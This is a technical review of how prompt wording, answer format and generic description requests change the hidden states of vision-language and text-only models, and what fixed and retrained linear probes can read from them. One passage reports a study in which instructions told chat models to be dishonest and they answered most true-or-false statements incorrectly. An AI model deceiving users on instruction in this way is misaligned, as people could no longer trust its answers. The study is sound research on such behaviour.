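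The table combines this result with the rules for distances and angles in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) and the properties of CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). "Can fail" means the measurement fails for some changes of that kind.

| Change to every state | Fixed probe | Retrained probe, no penalty | Nearest neighbours by distance | Cosine distances | CKA between prompts |
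|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | Can fail | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Stays at 1 |
| Rotation or reflection | Can fail | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stays at 1 |
| Uniform scaling | Can fail | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stays at 1 |
| Invertible axis scaling or mixing | Can fail | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Can fall |
| Shrinking a direction into noise | Can fail | Can fail | Can change | Can change | Can fall |

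### When a direction becomes too small to read

In practice, researchers can rarely train a probe without a penalty. If each state has more numbers than there are training examples, an unpenalised probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related limit for similarity measures. If a measure is unchanged by any invertible linear map, it gives the same result for every full-rank set of states once each state has at least as many numbers as there are examples. This limit applies when researchers compare states of 4,096 numbers each across 1,000 photographs.

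With a penalty, the size of a direction starts to matter. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give the weights for ridge regression, a common penalised method, as

w = (1/n)(C + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz

where n is the number of examples, X contains the centred states, C is their covariance matrix, z contains the labels, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example with the four photographs, let the label be 1 for dogs and −1 for wolves. If the first number is s for dogs and −s for wolves, the probe's scores are s²/(s² + λ) for dogs and the negative of that for wolves. With λ = 0.1 and s = 1, the scores are 0.91 and −0.91. If a prompt shrinks s to 0.01, they become 0.001 and −0.001.

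The signs are still right, so without noise the probe would still work. But suppose a later step in the model adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first number. When s was 1, the species signal was ten times as large as this noise. When s is 0.01, the signal is a tenth of the noise, and even the best probe on that number would be right only about 54 percent of the time. Retraining the probe can't help, because the information is now mostly lost. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) shows more generally that when noise is equally strong in every direction, the distances between states determine the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one could recover the stimulus from those states. Distances can therefore be very informative about how well a realistic probe would work, even when they reveal little about an ideal noiseless one.

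CKA is a poor way to detect such a loss. Harvey and colleagues show that it measures how well the best linear readouts of two sets of states agree on average over many possible labels, and a single attribute may contribute little to that average. In the example, shrinking the species number to 0.01 leaves the CKA between the old and new states at 0.97, because the larger scene number dominates. Multiplying the species number by 3 instead loses nothing but lowers the CKA to 0.62, so a researcher who judged prompts by CKA alone would prefer the prompt that almost erased the species.

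### Fixed and retrained probes on real requests

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests showed that later text cannot reach the image tokens, also used both kinds of probe at the final input position. They trained the probes on two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, to separate hazardous examples from harmless ones. They did this at four layers each of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2, giving 16 combinations of model, layer and benchmark. They then replaced each example's request with a placeholder or another example's request, without changing the probes.

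The scores moved by 0.26 to 1.86 standard deviations (the table in the same paper gives 0.29 to 1.50), and 6.3 to 32.2 percent of the predictions flipped. The flips do not by themselves establish that the final state combines the picture with the request to represent the danger.

The retrained probes do not support that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on the states with the placeholder and compared how well they ranked hazardous examples above harmless ones. If the real requests had supplied useful information, the new probes should have done worse. They did at least as well in 15 of the 16 combinations, but some photographs appeared in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the results. When the team kept the photographs separate, the new probes did at least as well in 12 of 16, and the largest advantage for the real requests was only 0.017 on a scale where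 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The labels in these benchmarks depend almost entirely on the picture, so this result doesn't mean that the models ignore requests. In MSSBench, for example, each of the 578 photographs appears with several requests but keeps the same label, so the request can't help a probe predict it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. With the placeholder, retrained probes scored exactly 0.5, because nothing distinguished a photograph's two examples. With the real requests, they scored between 0.87 and 0.96. The fixed probes' scores moved by 0.98 to 1.48 standard deviations, within the range for the public benchmarks. So a fixed probe's scores can move by similar amounts whether or not the prompt contains information about the label.

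We also can't tell from the movements and flips which kind of map the prompt applied to the states. It helps to check whether the fixed probe still ranks the examples correctly. If the prompt only added the same shift to every state, the ranking would be intact and a new threshold would repair the probe, but a new threshold would not be enough if the relevant direction had rotated.

In some cases the real requests made the hazard harder to read. For SmolVLM2 on MSSBench, with the photographs kept separate, probes trained on the placeholder states scored about 0.09 higher than probes trained on the real-request states at every layer tested. A plausible explanation is that the requests varied between examples, so each state received a different shift. For example, suppose that the beach wolf and the snow dog receive a prompt that adds (3, 0), while the other two photographs receive a prompt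 that adds nothing. The dogs are now at (1, 2) and (4, −2), and the wolves at (2, 2) and (−1, −2). The line between the two dogs crosses the line between the two wolves, so no linear probe can separate the species, even after retraining. If all four photographs had received the same prompt, they would all have shifted equally, and a retrained probe could have corrected for the shift.

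## What does a generic description prompt leave out?

Fine distinctions, such as a bird's species, can be much less prominent in the hidden state at the final input position when the prompt is a generic request like "Describe the image briefly" than when it asks for that attribute. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on choosing example images, in which the generic request lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points on bird species but only 5 on textures. The experiment measured how well the hidden states worked for finding similar images, so it doesn't show that they no longer contained information about the species.

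### Choosing examples by their hidden states

A model often does better at an unfamiliar task if the prompt first shows it a few solved examples, a technique called in-context learning. The examples need to be relevant, so researchers use a retriever, a program that searches a bank of labelled images for the ones most similar to the new image. In *TaskVICL*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) base this search on the model's hidden states. They give the model each image, both the new one and those in the bank, with its task text and record the state at the final input position in every layer, before the model answers.

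The similarity between two inputs a and b is the average of their cosines over all layers:

s(a, b) = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_ℓ(a), h_ℓ(b))

where L is the number of layers and h_ℓ(a) is the state of input a at layer ℓ. Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each state. If the cosine were 0.9 in half of the layers and 0.7 in the other half, the similarity would be 0.8. The four most similar images go into a new prompt with their questions and correct answers, the new image follows, and the same model answers.

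The task text therefore appears twice, once in the extraction prompt and again in the final prompt. To isolate its effect on the hidden states, Wang and colleagues replaced it with "Describe the image briefly" in the extraction prompt but kept it in the final prompt, so the replacement could change the result only by changing which four examples the model saw.

The tests used texture photographs (DTD), photographs of 200 bird species (CUB), and questions about images that require outside knowledge (OK-VQA). The table shows percentages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

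| How the four examples were chosen | Textures (DTD) | Bird species (CUB) | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, task text | 84.04 | 81.50 | 60.75 |
| Hidden states, generic text | 78.56 | 46.29 | 54.07 |
| Hidden states, generic text and list of classes | 83.78 | 69.18 | Not applicable |
| Average output of the vision encoder | 82.66 | 78.51 | 57.39 |
| At random | 58.78 | 28.34 | 57.14 |
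| No examples | 67.07 | 37.18 | 58.74 |

Adding the list of classes to the generic text recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on textures and about two-thirds of it on birds. But a list of 200 bird species makes the task fairly obvious, so this prompt is no longer generic. Even with the list, accuracy on birds was 12 points lower than with the full task text, which told the model to classify the image into one species.

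The generic text for CUB still ended with "Return exactly one valid label and no explanation", even though it didn't list the valid labels, so it was not a plain description request. A description request alone might give a better or worse result. The test also covered only one generic wording and one model.

The score on OK-VQA dropped for a different reason. The generic text left out the question, so the retriever could find similar pictures but not similar questions, and the examples it chose were worse than random ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the examples' correct answers with the model's own guesses, the score fell by 6.14 points for examples chosen with the task text but by only 0.80 for those chosen with the generic text. The correct answers had hardly helped in the generic case, probably because they answered other questions. The OK-VQA result is therefore weak evidence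 about which visual details the generic states contained. The bird result is better evidence because every bird photograph had the same task.

### Two questions about the same photograph

With the NICO++ dataset, researchers can change the task while keeping the image the same. Each photograph shows one of 60 kinds of object in one of six contexts, such as grass or water. Wang and colleagues asked one question about the object and another about the context for each of 1,080 photographs, and retrieved four examples for each question. The two sets shared only 12.08 percent of their images, or about half an image out of four on average.

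The retrieved images differed according to what the question asked about. When it asked about the object, 92.50 percent of them showed the same object as the new photograph, and when it asked about the context, 58.98 percent had the same context. A retriever that used only image features from CLIP, a widely used image encoder, could not take the question into account, so it chose the same images both times. Of those, 69.19 percent matched the object and 44.42 percent matched the context.

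Every photograph in the bank appeared with both questions, so the retriever could have matched the type of question and still returned the same photographs. It mostly returned different ones, which shows that the request strongly affects which images have similar states. The team didn't report which neighbours a description request would give on NICO++, so they might resemble those for the object question, those for the context question, or neither.

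A separate comparison of attention offers a clue. For 300 images from each of five datasets, the team measured how much attention the final input position paid to the object that the task asked about. They used the ratio

density = (object's share of attention to the image) / (object's share of the image area)

so a value of 1 means that the object received no more attention than its size would predict. They compared the task text with a question about the context, a request for a generic description, and a prompt with no question.

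| Dataset | Task | Context | Description | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.585 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.844 | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Dogs | 1.076 | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.643 |
| Pets | 1.056 | 0.451 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| NICO++ | 0.970 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.523 |

A bird that filled a fifth of the picture would receive about 17 percent of the image attention under the task text and 11 percent under the description request. In all five datasets, the description request was much closer to having no question than to the task, which is somewhat reassuring for researchers who want a neutral prompt. But it slightly increased attention to the object in all five, while the context question reduced it.

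These figures are averages over all 36 layers, but the task text's effect appeared mainly after about layer 18. They also leave out visual information that arrives through the text tokens. The location of attention doesn't show which attribute the model extracts there, since a model could attend to a bird equally strongly to find its species or its colour.

### A description request is also a task

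"Describe the image" names no attribute, but it asks for a caption, and captions mention only some of what is in a picture. The model uses the hidden state at the final input position to start its reply, so under this prompt that state may favour the details captions usually mention.

Captions usually mention everyday categories. Psychologists have long known that people tend to say "dog" rather than "animal" or the name of a breed. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two models to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. The everyday word appeared in 60 percent of Llama 3.2 Vision's descriptions and 52 percent of Molmo's. The other descriptions were not necessarily more specific, since they could also be broader terms or mistakes.

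This preference could explain why the generic prompt did so much worse on birds than on textures. The word "bird" applies to every photograph in CUB, so it can't help separate the species. By contrast, many of the texture classes have ordinary descriptive words as names, such as "striped".

Another TaskVICL comparison gives some support to this explanation. Wang and colleagues had Qwen write a short description of each image and chose examples by comparing these descriptions instead of hidden states. On textures, accuracy was 78.88 percent with word matching, 78.35 percent with a text-embedding model, and 78.56 percent with hidden states from the generic prompt. On birds, the corresponding figures were 45.31, 55.68 and 46.29 percent. The hidden states were therefore about as useful as a short written description. But similar scores can have different causes, and the team didn't check whether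 the descriptions and hidden states led to the same choice of examples.

In *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models*, Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different model and prompt wording. They gave Llama 3.2 Vision the prompt "Describe the image in one word" and took the last layer's hidden state at the final input position. They then added the name of an attribute to the prompt and scored, from 0 to 100, how highly each image's matches ranked among its neighbours.

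For computer-generated pictures of cars, naming the attribute in the prompt raised the score from 76.6 to 88.0 for the car's model, from 6.6 to 14.7 for its colour and from 5.6 to 17.8 for the background colour. The car's model was already prominent under the generic prompt, while the score for background colour more than tripled. Scores also rose for all four clothing attributes tested on fashion photographs, ranging from a small gain for fit (53.6 to 57.8) to a large one for garment type (17.8 to 33.7).

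The word "briefly" may matter too. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) tested how well a text-only model could answer questions about images from captions alone. Captions from Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 52.88 with a prompt for a very short caption and 81.20 with a prompt for a detailed description. Across the models tested, the short captions averaged 21 words and the detailed ones 317. Even detailed captions left things out. GPT-5 answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly with the images, but accuracy was about 9 points lower when the text-only model answered from GPT-5's captions.

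The comparison also shows that inferring a hidden state's contents from a caption is risky. The same models produced the longer captions from the same images, so they must have been able to extract many details that the short captions omitted. A description prompt may make such details less prominent at the final position without removing them from the model.

### Is the species missing or just harder to find?

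Even the hidden states from the generic prompt contained information useful for identifying birds. Using them to select examples gave an accuracy of 46.29 percent, compared with 28.34 percent for random examples. The useful information could have been about the species itself or about related features such as colour and habitat.

The vision encoder's output contained much more information about the species. Examples chosen by averaging this output, which the prompt can't affect, gave 78.51 percent. The language model therefore received enough information to match birds fairly well, but the final position's hidden states did not reflect it clearly under the generic prompt.

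One possible reason is that the task text makes the model prepare to name a species at the final position. Wang and colleagues tested a retriever that compared only the log probabilities the model assigned to the 200 species names. Its accuracy was 80.88 percent, close to the 81.50 percent from the hidden states. These probabilities can be useful even when the most probable name is wrong, because photographs of one species may lead to similar mistakes. Without examples, Qwen named the right species for only 37.18 percent of the photographs, yet 72.20 percent of the examples retrieved with the task text showed the right species. A request for a description does not call for a reply that starts with a species name, so the model may never bring this information together in the final state.

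Answer preparation can't fully explain these results. On the context questions in NICO++, hidden states gave 63.70 percent, compared with 53.80 percent for label probabilities. For birds, the two methods had similar accuracy but shared only about half of their retrieved examples.

In retrieval, differences in pose or background can outweigh a difference in species. A shift shared by all the hidden states can also change which images are most similar, because Wang and colleagues did not subtract the average state. A retrained linear probe can correct for both effects.

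The team did train something close to a probe, a linear map that reduces each state to 256 numbers and brings images with the same label closer together. With the task text, it raised accuracy on birds from 81.50 to 83.36 percent. They did not report bird results for a map trained with the generic text, which would have been the most useful comparison here. They tried the generic text with this method only on OK-VQA, where the score rose only from 54.07 to 54.33. They trained that map on just 33 questions with five different answers, so the result is weak evidence.

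The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could train one linear probe to identify species from the generic states of the 5,994 photographs in the bank and another from their task states, then test each on 5,794 new photographs, using the same prompt as in training. If the two did equally well, the generic prompt would have made species harder to identify by retrieval but not by linear probe. If only a more flexible classifier succeeded on the generic states, the species information would be present but not linearly readable. If both kinds of classifier failed on those states but a probe on the image tokens succeeded, the information had probably not reached the final position in a usable form. With about 30 training photographs per species, a small difference would be hard to interpret.

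The closest existing test uses embedding models, which are trained to compress an input into one vector for search. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions from such a vector without access to the image. They computed the vectors either from the image alone or from the image and the question together, and trained a separate language model for each kind.

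For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the score was 33.21 with the image alone and 65.56 with the question included. The gap was much larger for some kinds of content than for others:

| Content of the question | Image alone | Image and question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 62.67 | 81.67 |
| Text in photographs | 23.07 | 59.37 |
| Documents and charts | 13.88 | 55.64 |

This is evidence that retraining the reader doesn't always recover what a general-purpose vector leaves out, especially exact words and numbers. It is less clear what the figures mean for ordinary chat models, which aren't trained to summarize the image in their hidden states. The team also prepared the training data differently in the two cases, so the question may not explain the whole gap.

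A prompt that includes a question can also leave information out of the hidden states. When Li and colleagues gave the embedding model the wrong question but the reader the right one, the score was 25.60, lower than with no question in the vector. In one case, the reader had to name a colour in a basketball photograph, but the vector came from a question about a player's number, and the reader answered "14". The reader was trained on vectors made with matching questions, which may explain part of the problem. Still, a task prompt is probably a poor substitute for a generic one if the researcher wants to study several attributes with the same states.

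### Choosing a prompt to shape the state

Researchers who build embeddings usually want the text to influence the vector. Kawarada and colleagues included a one-word limit in their prompt to make the model compress the relevant information into its final state. When they removed the limit but still named the attribute, the score for car models fell from 88.0 to 56.5.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding puts its instruction in the system message, before the image, so the instruction can affect the image tokens too. The default, given in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is "Represent the user's input." Users can replace it with an instruction for their own task. The embedding is the last-layer state of a special token added at the end of the input. The default instruction may work less well in an ordinary chat model, which wasn't trained to summarize its input in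 the final token's state.

A language model's final hidden state can be sensitive to small changes in the text if it hasn't been trained to serve as an embedding. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, found that adding one random token to the end of each sentence made embeddings from the last position perform poorly. They instead gave the model each sentence twice and averaged the hidden states of the second copy, where even the first word can draw on the whole sentence.

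Leaving out the prompt can also give poor results. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) compared the similarity between embeddings of single words with human ratings of the words' similarity. For the model voyage-3, the correlation was −0.07 with the bare words and 0.587 with the prompt "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word. A different prompt, "word:", worked best for BGE-large.

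## Does the exact wording matter, or only the presence of an instruction?

Both the exact wording and the presence of an instruction can matter, depending on how researchers read the hidden states. Replacing one verb in a question with a near-synonym can sharply lower the accuracy of a fixed probe at the final input position. Retrained probes seem much less sensitive to wording, although most of the evidence for this comes from text-only models. In both text-only and multimodal models, rewording usually has less effect if it keeps the same task and form of answer.

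### One question with small changes

Yu and Lee (2025) ran the most direct test on multimodal models in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs with an anchor question, "Does this image show an animal?", and an instruction to answer yes or no. At each of the model's 32 layers, they trained a linear probe to identify the dog's breed from the state at the final input position.

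The breed doesn't affect the answer, which is "yes" for every dog. Yu and Lee chose breeds because a coarser distinction, such as animals versus other things, would be so easy that a probe might keep working even after the hidden states had changed.

They then kept the probes fixed and tested them on new photographs, changing the question in one of these ways:

- Wording: "picture" instead of "image", or "feature" instead of "show"
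- Meaning: "plane" instead of "animal", so that the correct answer becomes "no"
- Answer format: 1 or 0 instead of yes or no

The comparison included only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both the anchor question and the changed one. The table compares the probes' accuracy under the changed question with their accuracy under the anchor question.

| Layers of LLaVA-1.5 | Wording | Meaning | Answer format |
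|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| 5–11 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| 12–15 | Lower at first, then recovering | Lower | Recovering |
| 16–32 | Nearly the same | Lower | Falling again |

Changing "show" to "feature" in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 40 percent at layer 13 but had little effect in the late layers. Testing only layer 13 would therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether wording matters than testing only layer 30.

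LLaVA-Next, which uses a different language model and more image tokens, followed much the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL-7B, new wording lowered accuracy from layer 2 through layer 10. In layers 21 to 28, accuracy returned to the anchor level when only the wording changed, but stayed low when the meaning changed.

Yu and Lee conclude that the early layers encode the picture before the model processes the wording. A simpler explanation is that little information about the wording has reached the final position by those layers. That position holds the same template token in every version of the prompt, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found that a new prompt changed the early-layer states there very little.

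Fixed probes also can't show whether the breed became harder to read, because a shift common to every photograph can lower their accuracy even when a retrained probe would be as accurate as before. When many breeds are similar, even a small shift can cause many errors, such as classifying beagles as foxhounds.

In the late layers, the fixed probes recover when the wording changes but the answer is still "yes". They get worse again when the question stays the same but a new answer format changes the token the model is about to write. The late states at the final position therefore seem to depend on the form of the answer as well as its meaning.

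### A list of answers can change the route

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar contrast between rewording a prompt and changing its answer format. They paired pictures that had the same question but different answers. At one layer, they replaced the states of the first picture's image tokens, question tokens or final token with the second picture's, and measured

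restoration = (P_swap − P_first) / (P_second − P_first)

where each P is the probability of the second picture's answer: after the swap, with the first picture, and with the second picture. If the swap raised this probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and it was 0.9 with the second picture, the score would be 0.5.

The main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to name an object. When the prompt asked for one word, swapping the question tokens had no effect at any layer, so the final position was taking the object's identity directly from the image tokens. The same swap had a substantial effect at several layers when the prompt listed the possible answers. Paraphrases that kept the task and the answer format did not change whether the object's identity passed through the question tokens.

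The difference barely showed in the model's accuracy, which was 100 percent with both formats on simple coloured shapes, and 97.9 percent without the list and 100 percent with it on photographs. For questions about where objects were, adding the list had little effect on the route.

An average that includes the question tokens could therefore depend on whether the prompt lists possible answers. The evidence is indirect, because a swap shows only which information the model uses, and the question tokens could also contain information it ignores.

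### Random words and missing instructions

Researchers have tested text-only models more thoroughly. In these experiments a sentence or longer text takes the place of the picture.

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) expected relevant prompts to make an attribute easier to read from the hidden states. They compared 26 templates: the unchanged text, five prompts for each of four tasks, and five strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" The tasks were detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a new probe for each template on states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three older text-only models.

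The table gives the probe's F1 scores for toxic comments. F1 combines the share of toxic comments the probe detects with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| States, last layer | Text alone | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts | Topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 | 61.09 |
| BERT, special first token | 58.64 | 59.39 | 59.97 | 60.22 | 59.94 |
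| RoBERTa, average | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 | 61.50 |
| GPT-2, average | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 |

In BERT, asking about toxicity was no better than asking about sentiment. In RoBERTa, random words did best, and in GPT-2, every kind of prompt did slightly worse than the text alone. Relevant prompts had no consistent advantage on the other datasets either.

Most differences were about one point or less. The largest were on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT's scores ranged from 47.84 to 51.26 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent, and with only 277 test examples the standard error is about 3 points, so these differences are very weak evidence of a real effect.

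Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also computed the vectors for the template and the comment separately and averaged the two. The scores for BERT's last layer then ranged only from 60.47 to 60.49. We would expect this small range, because averaging in a template's vector shifts every comment's vector by the same amount. A template can affect a retrained probe only if it interacts with the comment inside the model.

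*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested larger text-only models from the Llama family, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It compared ten minimal prompts, which gave no instructions, with ten prompts that stated the task and the possible labels. The models classified sentiment and news topics and answered multiple-choice knowledge questions.

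The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training, averaged 4.13 percent accuracy in its written sentiment answers with minimal prompts and 72.72 percent with instructions. However, the retrained probes could usually predict the correct label from the middle layers about equally well with either kind of prompt.

One exception was Llama-3.1, where instructions clearly helped the probes on the knowledge questions. The probes for the older Llama-2 stayed near chance on those questions. Accuracy usually peaked around layer 20 and fell to near chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues averaged the probe results over the prompts, so individual prompts may have differed more than the averages show.

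### Similar wordings and similar directions

A probe can stay accurate when the prompt changes but find the attribute in a different direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on the final-token states of four text-only chat models to separate true statements from false ones, then compared the probes' weight vectors. One set of probes used bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Another used the same statements with "Is the following correct?" in front and "Answer:" at the end.

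In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly at right angles for simple facts, but more similar in the last layers for arithmetic and for statements that required counting. By contrast, differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. The instructions included "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" and a question about whether the model was able to evaluate the statement.

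Much of the change in direction that Poulis and colleagues found when they added an instruction depended on the cue "Answer:" at the end. When they kept the instruction but removed this cue, the direction became very similar to the one for the bare statement. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, which may be partly because every instruction they compared ended with this cue.

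They also kept "Answer:" but replaced the instruction with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." Both prompts moved the direction away from the bare statement's direction, but less than the questions about truth did.

With most of the truth instructions, a probe trained on one-step or two-step arithmetic could classify simple facts almost perfectly. Without any prompt, the two-step probe did much worse. The random words and the request to read the sentence gave results similar to having no prompt. In these text-only studies, "Read the following sentence." is the closest equivalent to "Describe this image." The results are therefore some evidence that a generic instruction can change the hidden states without acting like a task prompt.

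Two probe directions can be at right angles even when the states still contain the same information. If all true statements had the state (1, 1) and all false ones (−1, −1), the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both separate them perfectly. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training statements and 4,096 numbers in each state, so many directions could have separated true from false statements. Still, the choice of direction was not arbitrary, because the same training method gave similar directions for the different truth instructions.

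### When a few words reverse the answer

Changing more words does not necessarily change the states more. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested text-only chat models with a neutral, a truthful or a deceptive instruction. The neutral instruction called the model "an AI assistant" and asked it to assess a statement as true or false. The truthful one added seven words, telling the model that it was honest, must always be truthful and should assess the statement correctly. The deceptive one was the same as the truthful one, but with "honest" changed to "dishonest", "truthful" to "deceptive" and "correctly" to "incorrectly".

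They converted the states at the final input position into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a state as a long list of features, most of them inactive. They averaged the features over each dataset, then compared the averages by their cosine and by

overlap = (features active under both prompts) / (features active under either prompt)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between the neutral and truthful averages stayed above 0.95 in every layer, and the overlap stayed above 0.80. With the deceptive prompt, both measures fell sharply between layers 10 and 16. Accuracy on simple positive statements followed the same pattern, at 97.33 percent with the neutral prompt, 97.14 percent with the truthful one and 10.25 percent with the deceptive one.

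The neutral prompt already asked about truth, so it counts here as a task prompt. Adding emphasis to that task changed the average state little, but we can't infer from this how a description request would compare. Averages also don't show changes in how individual statements are arranged. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on statements joined by "and" fell from 78.32 percent with the neutral prompt to 60.69 percent with the truthful one, so the close match in Llama may not hold in other models.

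Different tasks can also produce similar representational geometry. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of eight text-only chat models for 5,000 nouns. They put each noun into a question about its meaning or into the instructions for one of two word-association tasks. For comparison, they averaged the noun's states over 50 ordinary sentences.

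They compared the resulting similarities between nouns with the models' own choices of related words. The correlation was 0.43 for the meaning question and 0.46 for each of the two task prompts, but 0.35 for the ordinary sentences. The prompts also made the models look more alike. The correlation between a model's geometry and the average geometry of the other models was 0.79 to 0.80 with any of the three prompts, but 0.57 with the sentences. The sentences contained no instruction, but they also provided many different contexts, so the missing instruction may not be the cause of the lower correlations.

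### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | Measurement | Effect of different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Lee | Multimodal, 7–8 billion parameters | Fixed probes, final position | Large in middle layers, small in late ones |
| Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy | Text-only, small and older | Retrained probes, mostly averages from the last two layers | Mostly about a point or less |
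| Pecher and colleagues | Text-only, 3–13 billion | Retrained probes, every layer | Usually small in middle layers |
| Poulis and colleagues | Text-only, 2–9 billion | Probe directions, final position | Small between truth instructions, large compared with no prompt |
| Long and colleagues | Text-only, 8–9 billion | Average features, final position | Small unless the instruction reversed the answer |
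| Schiekiera and colleagues | Text-only, 7–14 billion | Similarities between the nouns' own states | Small between prompts, larger compared with ordinary sentences |

The type of probe explains much of the disagreement, since a change in direction can make a fixed probe inaccurate but not a retrained one. The low similarities that Poulis and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the stable accuracy that Pecher and colleagues found.

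Averaging the hidden states probably also hides some of the effect of wording. For toxic comments in BERT, scores varied across the groups of templates by 0.92 points with the averaged states and by 1.58 points with the special first token.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy point out that their models may have been too small, or trained on too little text, to benefit from prompts. The models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so "Check for toxicity" may have worked more like extra words than a request. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reworded questions about truth for two newer text-only models. It found that rewording had no effect on its probes in any layer of Llama-3.1, but had large effects in Gemma-2, especially in the early layers.

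Probes for simple facts were already almost perfect on bare statements, so an instruction could hardly have improved them. Differences are more likely to appear on harder tasks, as they did on the knowledge questions that Pecher and colleagues used. Likewise, TaskVICL's generic prompt hurt results much more on bird species than on textures.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found something similar in text-only models. On the harder of its prediction targets, probes trained on the same model were quite sensitive to a shortened prompt, while the scores of probes transferred from other models changed by only about one point out of 100 on average. The paper tentatively suggests that the strongest same-model probes rely on features that work only with a particular model and style of prompt.

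### Sensitive answers and sensitive hidden states

Studies of models' answers often find that wording has large effects, but they don't measure hidden states. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 types of prompt on ten multimodal models, using multiple-choice questions about images and video. The changes included different labels for the options, spelling mistakes, threats of penalties and requests to play a role. Minor changes in phrasing or structure moved accuracy by up to 15 percent for some models and prompts. A larger change, telling GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student, roughly halved their accuracy.

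Most of the altered text came after the picture, so in models with an ordinary causal mask, such as Qwen2-VL, any effect it had on accuracy must have arisen at positions after the picture.

Average accuracy can also stay about the same when individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) paraphrased questions about microscope slides for four multimodal systems, and 8 to 23 percent of the answers changed, with no detectable change in accuracy. Similarly, two probes for a yes-or-no attribute that are each 90 percent accurate under different prompts could disagree on up to 20 percent of the inputs.

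A model's answer can change easily when its top options have similar probabilities. With the minimal sentiment prompts that Pecher and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability was 0.006 for "negative" and 0.019 for "positive". Almost all the rest went to words that weren't labels, so the model usually didn't answer with a label. Even comparing only the two labels meant comparing tiny probabilities, although a probe could recover the sentiment from the middle layers.

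A model may also have quite different hidden states under two prompts that it answers equally well. Yu and Lee kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answers, and their fixed probes still lost about 40 percent of their accuracy at one layer.

But answers and hidden states generally seem to tolerate similar kinds of change. *PARC* (2025) found that vision-language models' answers held up better under simple rephrasing than under changes that altered the correct answer.

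### What applies to multimodal models

Yu and Lee found that in three multimodal models, as in text-only models, fixed probes fail after a small rewording of the prompt. There is also evidence from multimodal models that the answer format has an effect.

We can infer little about averaged image tokens from the small effects that Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found. In BERT and RoBERTa, a template can affect every word of the text whether it comes before or after that word, but in most multimodal models an instruction placed after the image can't affect the image tokens.

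None of these studies retrained probes on a multimodal model under several wordings of a generic request, so it is unknown whether a probe could read a bird's species equally well under "Describe this image." and "What is in this picture?" One might lead the model to start its answer with "The image shows" and the other with "A bird". If so, Yu and Lee's results for answer format suggest that the late layers at the final position would differ most.

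The effect of "Answer:" should also be tested in multimodal models. A chat template normally ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn, and these may act as a similar cue. If so, even an input with no typed instruction would contain part of what changed the truth directions in Llama. The multimodal experiments covered here used images or video, so the effect of rewording on the hidden states of audio models is still unknown.

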